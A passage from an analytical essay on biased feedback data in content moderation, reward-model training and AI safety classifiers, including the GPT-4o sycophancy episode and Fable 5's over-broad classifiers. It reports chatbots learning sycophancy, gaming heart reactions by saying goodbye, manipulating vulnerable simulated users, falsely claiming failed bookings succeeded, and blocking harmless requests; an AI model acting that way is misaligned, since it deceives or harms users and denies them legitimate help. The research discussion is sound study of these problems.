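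It is less clear how many deserving people the form deterred. Of the 311 who gave up, 259 had not been abusive. Moderators granted slightly fewer appeals in the group with the form. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the numbers are small enough that the form could have prevented as many as half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded. Atreja and colleagues note that people whose first language isn't English may have found the questions harder, but they had no demographic data to check this.

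The form reduced the number of unsuccessful appeals that moderators saw from 390 to 89 but hardly changed the number of successful ones. A model trained on the outcomes would therefore lose most of its examples of decisions to uphold while keeping most of its examples of decisions to reverse.

### When the classifier chooses what people review

Platforms can send any post to a reviewer without waiting for a complaint. But in the spring of 2023, Facebook had 15,000 reviewers for about 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month, so software has to choose which posts they review. Lykouris and Weng (2024) model that choice in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They point out that Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to train its technology, so choosing posts for review also determines which posts get labels for training.

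Their model has three steps:

1. A post arrives. The classifier sees its type, meaning its recorded features, but not how harmful it really is. It keeps or removes the post at once.
2. The classifier decides whether to add the post to a queue for human review.
3. When a reviewer is free, the classifier picks a post from the queue. The reviewer finds out how harmful it is and corrects any mistake, and the ruling becomes a label.

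A post gets no label unless it enters the queue. For the second step, platforms commonly use two thresholds: they remove posts with high harm scores, keep those with low scores, and send the rest to reviewers.

Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviewers' time. Let c be the harm a post does in each period it stays up, where c is negative if the post does good. Keeping every post of a type loses the average of max(c, 0), and removing them all loses the average of max(−c, 0). Without a review, the classifier can do no better than choose the smaller loss.

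Suppose 90% of posts in a certain joke format do 1 unit of good and 10% do 5 units of harm. Their average net harm, c, is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4, so the classifier keeps them all, allowing an average of 0.5 units of avoidable harm per post. Posts of another type are equally likely to do 0.1 units of good or 0.1 units of harm. Their average c is zero, and either keeping or removing them loses only 0.05 units per post compared with correct decisions. A two-threshold system may send these borderline posts to reviewers, although reviewing the jokes would save ten times as much per post. Lykouris and Weng instead propose a rule that weighs the loss a review would avoid over a post's lifetime against the delay to other posts in the queue.

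This calculation requires knowing how harmful each type of post is, which the platform has to learn from the reviews. A rule that considers only the benefit of deciding the current post correctly will collect too few labels. For example, posts with a new code word might be nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless. A few reviews would settle which, while a wrong guess would affect every later post with that word. Lykouris and Weng therefore give priority in the queue to posts of types that the classifier may be getting wrong, but admit only one such post at a time so that these posts don't use up the reviewers' capacity.

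Selection by recorded features is easier to correct for than selection by appellants, who often know things that the platform doesn't. Reviewed posts should resemble unreviewed posts of the same type. But in the model, reviewers are always right, and there are no appeals or reports, which would reintroduce the complainants' private information.

### Meta's switch to user reports

In January 2025 Meta reduced its use of automatic detection. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would concentrate on illegal content and severe violations, and that the company would wait for users to report less severe ones. Meta would also require higher confidence from the filters before they removed a post. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff, in which Meta would catch "less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent posts. In March the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign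 group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas.

Meta's own figures show fewer wrongful removals and no general surge in harmful content. Before the change, the company estimated that one or two in ten removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company had halved its mistakes while the prevalence of harmful content stayed about the same in most areas. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that about one in ten removals worldwide was still a mistake between July and September.

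A platform that removes less content also makes fewer wrongful removals, so its mistakes can fall sharply while its accuracy improves only modestly. Suppose it goes from 1,000 removals a day with 150 mistakes to 370 removals with 37 mistakes. Mistakes fall by 75%, but the error rate among removals falls only from 15% to 10%.

The prevalence figures are the best evidence that the change did little harm, because they don't depend on anyone's complaint. Meta found most of them steady again in the first half of 2026. The main increase was in violent and graphic content, which rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram. Meta attributes this rise to world events. But Meta also changed its hate-speech policy in January 2025, so some posts that once counted as violations may no longer do so.

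An average over all views can also hide a change in a small community. Suppose closed groups account for 1% of views, and violating posts' share of those views doubles from 1% to 2%. Overall prevalence then rises by 0.01 percentage points, which is no more than the width of the ranges that Meta publishes. Waiting for user reports is also most likely to fail in these groups.

Social Media Today notes that in the EU, Facebook reports of hate speech fell by about 19% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and reports of bullying and harassment by about 30%. There may have been less abuse, or users may have become less willing to report it. Problems with the reporting tools may also have contributed. The Commission made a preliminary finding, which Meta disputes, that Meta's mechanisms for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions don't comply with the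 DSA, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

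## Reward models trained on feedback that users volunteer

Users have no single reward model decision to appeal, because the model's mistakes reach them only as habits of the finished chatbot, such as flattery. They can still react to individual answers by rating them thumbs up or down, copying them or sharing them. When developers train the reward model on these reactions, users choose which answers get a label, as they do with appeals, and most answers get none.

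### Training on paid comparisons

To train a reward model, developers usually show a paid annotator a prompt and two answers, and the annotator picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r. The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

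If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 73%. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(annotator prefers the chosen answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picks A and 1.31 if the annotator picks B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss, which raises the scores of chosen answers relative to those of rejected ones. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it.

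Here the developer decides which answers get a label, and the annotator has to choose even where an ordinary user would have said nothing. But Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion to report. For 18.6% of prompts, dropping the least consistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether an answer was harmful. Annotators' preferences may also differ from users'. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as an open question whether preferences gathered in a professional setting suit the people who later use the model.

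### What silence means

Chatbot users normally see one answer at a time, so there is no pair to compare. The developer can instead record y = 1 if the answer got a thumbs-up, copy or share and y = 0 if it didn't, and train the model's estimate q with the usual loss for yes-or-no outcomes:

loss = −[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

A thumbs-down is a fairly clear negative, but users have no equivalent way to signal the opposite of copying or sharing an answer. Someone who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have been satisfied just reading it. Giving no feedback is also by far the most common response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Meta, reports that users give a Love reaction, a heart emoji, to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages.

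A reward model that treats missing feedback as a 0 learns how often users respond to an answer, which depends on both whether they like it and how often they respond to answers they like. Suppose copying an answer counts as positive feedback. Users like 60% of a chatbot's factual answers and copy half of those, while they like 80% of its conversational replies but copy only 5% of those. The copy rates are 30% and 4%, so the model will score factual answers far higher, although users like them less.

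This mistake may do little damage, because many training methods only compare answers to the same prompt. The damage is greater when the wording of an answer changes how often people respond. Meta's users often gave a heart to close a conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so a chatbot trained to get hearts can do so by saying goodbye.

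### Separating liking from acting

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to separate the two. Their method, ImplicitRM, starts from the equation

Y = Y* × T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on it, and Y is 1 if the log shows a copy. Only one of the four possible combinations leaves a trace:

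| Group | Likes the answer (Y*) | Disposed to act (T) | Copy in the log (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative and active | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and passive | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative and passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With every Y* in hand, a developer could train on the yes-or-no loss above, using Y* as the label. ImplicitRM replaces the unknown Y* with a weight w, the estimated probability that the user liked the answer given what the log shows. Let p be the model's current estimate that a user likes the answer, and t its estimate that a user acts. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the weight and the loss are

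w = 1 if the user copied the answer, and w = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt) if not

L = −(1/N) Σ [w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p)]

For an uncopied conversational reply with p = 0.8 and t = 0.05, w is 0.76/0.96, or 0.79. The loss counts the reply as mostly approved, because people rarely copy conversational replies. For an uncopied factual answer with p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, w is 0.43. A second loss of the same form trains t. The algorithm computes the weights from the current p and t, holds the weights fixed while it improves p and t slightly, and repeats.

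Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals the ideal one on average if the estimated group probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption because those probabilities depend on p, which the developer is trying to learn. The derivation also requires that liking and acting be unrelated once the prompt and answer are known, a form of missing at random. Finally, it assumes that nobody copies or shares an answer they dislike, so users who share an answer to mock it would be counted as satisfied.

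A more basic problem is that only the product of p and t can be estimated from the log. A copy rate of 30% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.5, p = 0.5 and t = 0.6, or p = 0.3 and t = 1. The algorithm can settle on any of these pairs, because recomputing the weights gives the same pair back. Heckman's selection model needed a variable that affects approval but has no other link to repayment. Here the developer would need something that affects copying but not liking, such as a randomly placed copy button. ImplicitRM estimates both p and t from the same text, so it has no such variable.

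Wang and colleagues took three public datasets with explicit ratings, hid most of that information to imitate users' silence, and tested how well each method recovered the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the reward model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat silence as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
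| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from not treating users' silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. ImplicitRM beats the best of these methods by 0.03 to 0.05.

The simulated conditions were also easier than real use. As the paper describes it, simulated users acted on every answer they liked, and the researchers then randomly removed some of the positive feedback to reach a chosen response rate. A liked factual answer and a liked conversational reply would be equally likely to get feedback, so the experiments hardly test the problem that ImplicitRM was designed for. The researchers compared response rates from 10% to 90% of liked answers, and the rate among Meta's users is far lower unless they dislike nearly all the answers they get.

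Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots to be safe. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, one 7-billion-parameter model responded safely 84% of the time when the reward model had treated silence as dislike, and 93% of the time with ImplicitRM. But the simulated users "liked" answers that annotators had rated less harmful. A real user who asks for malware and gets it will probably copy it, which would count as positive feedback for a harmful answer.

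### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of honesty.

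A new signal can do this even if the old one doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If the developer adds the thumbs signal at half weight, the frank answer still scores higher, 1.10 to 1.05, but at full weight the flattering answer does, 1.5 to 1.2.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares them with the rest, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user data. It later called this the wrong decision.

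OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was concerned enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the restored version, from March, was also sycophantic. The signal added in April therefore can't fully explain the sycophancy.

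Afterwards, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let behavior problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, which would bring in more volunteered feedback. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It later listed reduced sycophancy among the improvements in GPT-5, which came out that August.

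### Who responded, and what they rewarded

Two explanations of the thumbs signal's role in this are easy to confuse. The users who rated answers may have been unusually fond of flattery, or they may have been typical, in which case most people reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

Volunteered ratings alone can't show whether most users prefer a kind of answer or whether the users who prefer it rate more often. Suppose 30% of users prefer flattering answers and rate 10% of what they read, while the other 70% prefer frank answers and rate 1%. For every 1,000 answers read, the first group supplies 30 ratings and the second 7, so 81% of the ratings favor flattery. The result would be the same if 81% of users preferred flattery and everyone rated equally often. Collecting ratings from a random sample of users would expose the problem in the first case, but in the second it would confirm that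 most users prefer flattery.

The A/B test is some evidence for the second explanation. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the new version were more likely to come back daily, a measure that can include people who never rate anything. But people may return to a chatbot for reasons other than approval, and a minority of keen users could account for much of the increase. After the release, OpenAI's most vocal users hated the flattery, but they were volunteers too, so we can't tell from their complaints what the typical user thought.

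OpenAI has not published who rated answers, how often they did so, or how they differed from users who didn't, so the public evidence can't show how much each explanation contributed, and both may be right. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which is a version of the second explanation. If people enjoy flattery today and regret it next month, ratings collected from every user after every answer would still favor flattery.

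*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, has a similar limit. It covers more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated and looks for "disempowerment potential", such as the chatbot confirming a user's false belief or making a moral judgment on the user's behalf. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Users marked down the harm they noticed, and the share was well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's advice, for instance by sending messages it had drafted, and showed signs of regret.

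This is good evidence that raters often reward such answers, but everyone in the data chose to rate, and Sharma and colleagues warn that these conversations differ from ordinary traffic. They also tested a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The bias in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't have to carry over to a reward model with other sources of labels, though this model didn't counteract it either.

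### Simulated users in 2024

Before the GPT-4o episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how badly such training could go. They had a chatbot talk to simulated users, which were other language models, trained it on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle. They used KTO, a method that trains on single answers marked good or bad and does not need pairs of answers to compare.

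In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about urges such as taking drugs. Some of them, whom the researchers called gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to act on those urges. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify the gameable users from background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent. The targeting also appeared when the researchers left out hints of gullibility and distinguished the gameable users in other ways.

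More feedback from the other 98% would not have corrected this, because the chatbot behaved well with them. The gameable users were satisfied and had nothing to report. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable user.

In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. For the therapy chatbot, they mixed in conventional safety data. Even at 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce the harmful behavior, but it improved scores on the standard tests.

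All of these results come from simulated users. The researchers concede that most real people would not respond as the gameable ones did, but their argument requires only that a small minority would.

### Later work on feedback from deployment

Other research has found value in the feedback users volunteer. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on ordinary conversations between people and chatbots, without annotated pairs. On standard tests, they matched or beat conventional reward models, including some about ten times their size. They were especially good at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, perhaps because people complain about long answers that are wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that training on the content of users' follow-up messages, such as a request for clarification, improved a model's answers to short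 questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

Another approach is to record signals that users give off without deciding to give feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tracked the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. Adding these data raised a reward model's accuracy at predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%. Every answer a worker reads can produce such a signal, so missing feedback is less of a problem, but the workers still had to agree to be watched through a webcam.

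User feedback can be misleading when users can't judge the result. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models every night on the day's attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. A separate model selected these attempts based on the users' reactions. In customer-service tasks, where the customer couldn't see whether the job was done, it classified the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it kept were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

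In shopping tasks, users knew whether they had got the right product, but an early version of the reaction reader counted it as approval when users politely gave up, and three of five runs collapsed. A later version discarded feedback that contained no clear verdict. With it, four of five runs stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks. Their performance then declined because the filter kept the labels clean but left too few of them, and by day 60 they were no better than runs in which the model judged its own work.

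Meta's test with Love reactions is the most direct evidence from a working product. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' comparisons. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the Love model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions. The team then trained two new versions, one with a small weight on Love reactions and one with three times that weight, and compared them with a baseline on at least a million prompts each.

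| | Baseline | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users responded as the reward model predicted, and the version with the small weight lost little helpfulness. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still talking.

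The heart-based reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Suppose the 1,000 blocks in the running example were refusals by the chatbot. Nearly all of them, the 600 correct and the 400 wrongful, would count as unloved. The 1,400 misses would get one or two hearts if they received them at the average rate. Han and colleagues tried to filter such refusals out of the training data, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the annotator-trained safety model to counter the bias. Safety scores still fell in both new versions.

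## Safety classifiers and refusals: complaints about wrongly blocked requests

A chatbot that has had refusal tuning can refuse a request in its own answer. A safety classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller model, can also flag the exchange, and the system then either blocks it or sends the request to a less capable chatbot.

Mistakes are easier to find with a classifier than with a trained refusal, because the system can log every block with a score and a category. A trained refusal leaves only text, which a person or another model has to recognize as a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, had one language model make this judgment, and a second model agreed with it on 89% of the replies that both labelled. A classifier's mistakes are also easier to fix, because engineers can retrain it or move its threshold without touching the chatbot. Correcting refusal tuning means changing how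 the chatbot behaves, and those changes tend to affect similar-looking requests too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a harmless programming question that a model may reject after safety training because it resembles a violent one.

Under either method, users' complaints can reveal wrongful refusals but hardly ever misses.

### How users react to a refusal

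Some users leave after a refusal. Kireyev measured this in old chatbot logs by relying on the partial randomness of chatbots' replies. The same model will refuse a risky-sounding prompt in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, so comparing the two shows the effect of the refusal. In 7 of the 13 sets of conversations that were large enough for a precise estimate, a refusal made users less likely to write again, by between 3 and 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other 6, though in one of them the estimated effect was positive, which Kireyev attributes to users who retried the refused request.

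These departures can't replace complaints as evidence of mistakes, since Kireyev didn't sort the refusals into justified and unjustified ones. User ratings have the same weakness. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated chatbot replies after reading a harmless or malicious motive for each request. The motive made almost no difference to their ratings, and they liked full compliance best in both cases. The style of the reply mattered more, with a vague, general answer reducing negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The participants were only playing a part, but people with real malicious aims seem even less likely to give a low rating to an answer that helps them.

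*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. A developer who treated dissatisfaction as a sign of a wrongful refusal could therefore teach the chatbot to make up answers.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic's own apps send a flagged request to a weaker Claude Opus model (a "fallback," in Anthropic's term) and notify the user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), developers who reach the model through their own software get a refusal with a stated category unless they have set up a fallback.

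Anthropic deliberately made these classifiers too broad. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The margin covered nearly all of biology. The system card reports that the underlying model rarely refuses harmless requests on its own, so most of Fable 5's wrongful blocks probably came from the classifiers.

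Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varies with what people ask. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of about 8% on one company's mixed set of tests and a refusal rate of about 35% on a set of long agent tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus answered the flagged questions and 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

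In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in a standard collection of exam questions.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

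An older Claude model answered all 120. The sample is small, and exam questions aren't typical of what users ask. But the tester could find these blocks without relying on complaints, because the tester knew beforehand that the questions were harmless. The zero for computer security, against nearly 100% at Vals AI, may mean that the classifier reacts to hacking tasks rather than textbook knowledge.

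Users who think a block was wrong can press "Send feedback". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that this feedback helps the company narrow its safeguards, but it doesn't promise a new decision on the request, as an appeal would. Users may also have little reason to complain, because they already have an answer from Opus. They may not even know whether the block was a mistake, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, and the cause may be text that the user never saw. These users can therefore know less than the operator does, although people who appeal often know more.

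Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon who were looking for misses reported that they had got past the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic judged the exposed behavior to be routine defensive work inside the safety margin, but trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This single report led to more blocking, whereas users' complaints push for less. Anthropic has since set up a program for security researchers to report such findings.

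### A safeguard that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave no notice. It applied to requests for help building frontier language models. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would answer such requests itself but less effectively, for example because the system had altered the prompt.

A researcher who got a weak answer could not tell whether the safeguard had fired or the model had done badly, so they didn't know whether there was a decision to appeal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the running example, that would be 30 of the 100,000 requests, and the operator would receive no appeals even if all 30 were harmless.

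People learned of the policy from a 319-page document and objected within hours. They mostly criticized the secrecy and the restriction itself, so their objections gave Anthropic a reason to change the policy but few, if any, labels for particular requests.

Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden one can be narrower, with "very few false positives". The tradeoff is real, because a notice that lets an innocent user object also tells an attacker that the classifier fired. But users could not dispute the claim about false positives while the safeguard stayed hidden, so Anthropic would have had to check it by reading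 a sample of the affected conversations.

Flagged requests now fall back to Opus like the others. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Users could not complain about this safeguard until they could see it, so complaints could only rise once it became visible, even if its error rate fell.

### How Anthropic made the August update

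On August 7, 2026 Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made it:

1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the collection of rules that separates allowed content from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
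3. Staff developed new training data from the revised rules.
4. They retrained the classifier on these data.
5. They checked that it still generally fired on harmful content and on dual-use research, meaning work that could serve either medicine or weapons.

In the running example, an operator who trained on complaints alone would have 80 wrongly blocked requests and 30 rightly blocked ones, but none of the 1,400 harmful requests that the old classifier let through. Someone who writes examples from rules can cover harmful requests of that kind, as well as harmless questions that no one complained about. The check in step 5 also needs known harmful examples, and complaints supply those only when a reviewer upholds the block.

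Rules also miss some cases. If no expert thinks of a harmless use, the training data may not include it, and a complaint is one way to discover the gap. Complaints seem more useful for deciding which rules to rewrite than as training data.

Anthropic can also look for wrongful blocks without waiting for complaints. When it launched Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of all traffic, partly to identify false positives. But according to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's announcement of the next version, eligible businesses can use that model with no data retention until a new system arrives that stores the records on the customer's side. By default, the customer would then do any human review. For those customers, Anthropic may no longer be able to read a request later to fill in a missing label.

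### Why fewer fallbacks need not mean fewer errors

A fallback count adds wrongful and correct blocks together, and leaves out misses. Suppose the launch classifier sent 1,000 biology requests to the weaker model, 20 of them harmful. Two possible updates both cut that number by 85%:

| | At launch | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful requests blocked | 20 | 20 | 5 |
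| Harmless requests blocked | 980 | 130 | 145 |
| New misses | – | 0 | 15 |
| Error rate among blocks | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Both updates prevent more than 800 wrongful blocks and would reduce complaints. Only update B lets through 15 harmful requests that the old classifier stopped, and complaints would not reveal them. Anthropic's final check is evidence that the real update was closer to A, but the company's announcement included no miss rate.

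The effect of a cut in blocks also depends on how many of the original blocks were wrong. Fable 5's launch classifier blocked almost all biology requests, so a large cut could come entirely from harmless requests. In the running example, 600 of the 1,000 blocks are correct. An 85% cut would leave 150 blocks, so at least 450 previously blocked harmful requests would get through.

The number of fallbacks can also drop because the rules changed. With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool fell by about 60%, partly because the company now allows people to use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Blocking a request for that kind of help was correct under the old rules but would now be wrong. Those interventions would have disappeared even if the classifier had not become any better at telling requests apart. The number of fallbacks would also drop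 if frustrated biologists stopped using the product.

Anthropic has used "false positive" in more than one sense. Its August announcement applies the term to very low-risk requests that the classifier blocks because they fall in the safety margin. Its system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and separately mentions harmless uses that the classifier blocks out of caution. By the system card's definition, a blocked high-school biology question at launch might not have been a false positive.

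The 85% figure has also changed meaning. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, while the Fable 5.1 announcement applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different measurements, though they could be close if such requests made up most of the fallbacks.

The current rules still block professional virologists, most of whom presumably have good intentions. A reviewer who applied the rules would uphold those blocks, and a classifier trained on the rulings would learn to keep blocking these users. Anthropic's remedy is an access program that uses information outside the request to vet people and organizations.

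### Account bans

Anthropic also bans accounts, and users can formally appeal a ban, unlike a blocked request. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives figures for the second half of 2025, published in January, and the first half of 2026, added in July. The last three rows of the table below are calculated from the others.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
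| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, while successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic's bans may have become less accurate, especially if the company reached 11.4 million bans by using broader or more automated detection. If 20% of wrongly banned people appealed in both periods and reviewers never erred, the error rate among bans would have risen from 0.6% to 1.8%.

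But the same figures fit a constant error rate. If 1% of bans were wrong throughout, the share of wrongly banned people who appealed must have risen from 12% to 37%. An easier appeals process or a change in who gets banned could explain that increase. Distillation can involve thousands of fake accounts, whose owners may just open new ones, whereas a paying customer who loses access to their work has a strong reason to appeal.

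The grounds for bans may have changed as well. Anthropic's help page lists usage policy violations, terms of service breaches and accounts created from an unsupported location. Location bans may be easier to reverse, because users can show where they live. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or better at spotting mistakes.

Delayed decisions could explain some of the rise. Anthropic warns that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal, so it may have decided some 2025 appeals in 2026, which would make the 2025 overturn rate too low and the 2026 rate too high. If Anthropic did decide every appeal correctly and within the same period, the error rate among bans could have been anywhere from 0.1% to 97% in 2025 and from 0.4% to 97% in 2026.

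Rulings on ban appeals would also make poor training data for a classifier that screens requests. A ban can be based on many conversations or on none, as when the problem is the user's location, so reversing it doesn't show which requests, if any, the classifier got wrong. A banned user can't make more requests from that account, so complaints about blocks there end too.

### Research on excessive refusals

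Recent research on reducing excessive refusals mostly doesn't use complaints as data. Researchers start with prompts already labelled harmful or harmless and check how the model responds. *RISA* (2026), for example, gives each prompt a target label of 1 for "refuse" or 0 for "answer". The labels therefore don't depend on who complains, and harmful prompts can be labelled as easily as harmless ones.

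Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, changed the examples used in refusal tuning. A typical example pairs a harmful request with a stock apology and an explanation of the danger. They suspected that the apology teaches models to react to alarming words, so they removed it and kept only the explanation. Models trained this way answered many more harmless questions that sounded dangerous.

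Refusal steering adjusts a model's internal activations to make it refuse more. This reduces harmful answers but also makes the model refuse harmless requests. *OPIUM* (2026) introduces a method that gets the model to answer many of these harmless requests again.

| Change | Harmless requests fully answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim: no stock apology, Llama model | 39% → 71% | 2% → 6% |
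| Kim and Kim: no stock apology, Mistral model | 49% → 75% | 0% → 6% |
| *OPIUM*: new method instead of ordinary steering, Qwen model | 38% → 61% | 14% → 28% |

All three models became more helpful and somewhat less safe. Without the last column, each change would look like a pure improvement. The rows for Kim and Kim use the less favorable of their two main sets of harmful prompts. On the other set, the Llama model stayed at 2% and the Mistral model went from 1% to 4%. The Qwen model answered 33% of harmful requests before any steering, so OPIUM kept only about a quarter of the safety gain from steering.

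Some methods seem to reduce refusals of harmless queries without reducing refusals of malicious ones. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) presents a method that adjusts how a model chooses its next word. On average, the method cut refusals of harmless queries by 10.35% and raised refusals of malicious ones by 0.13%.

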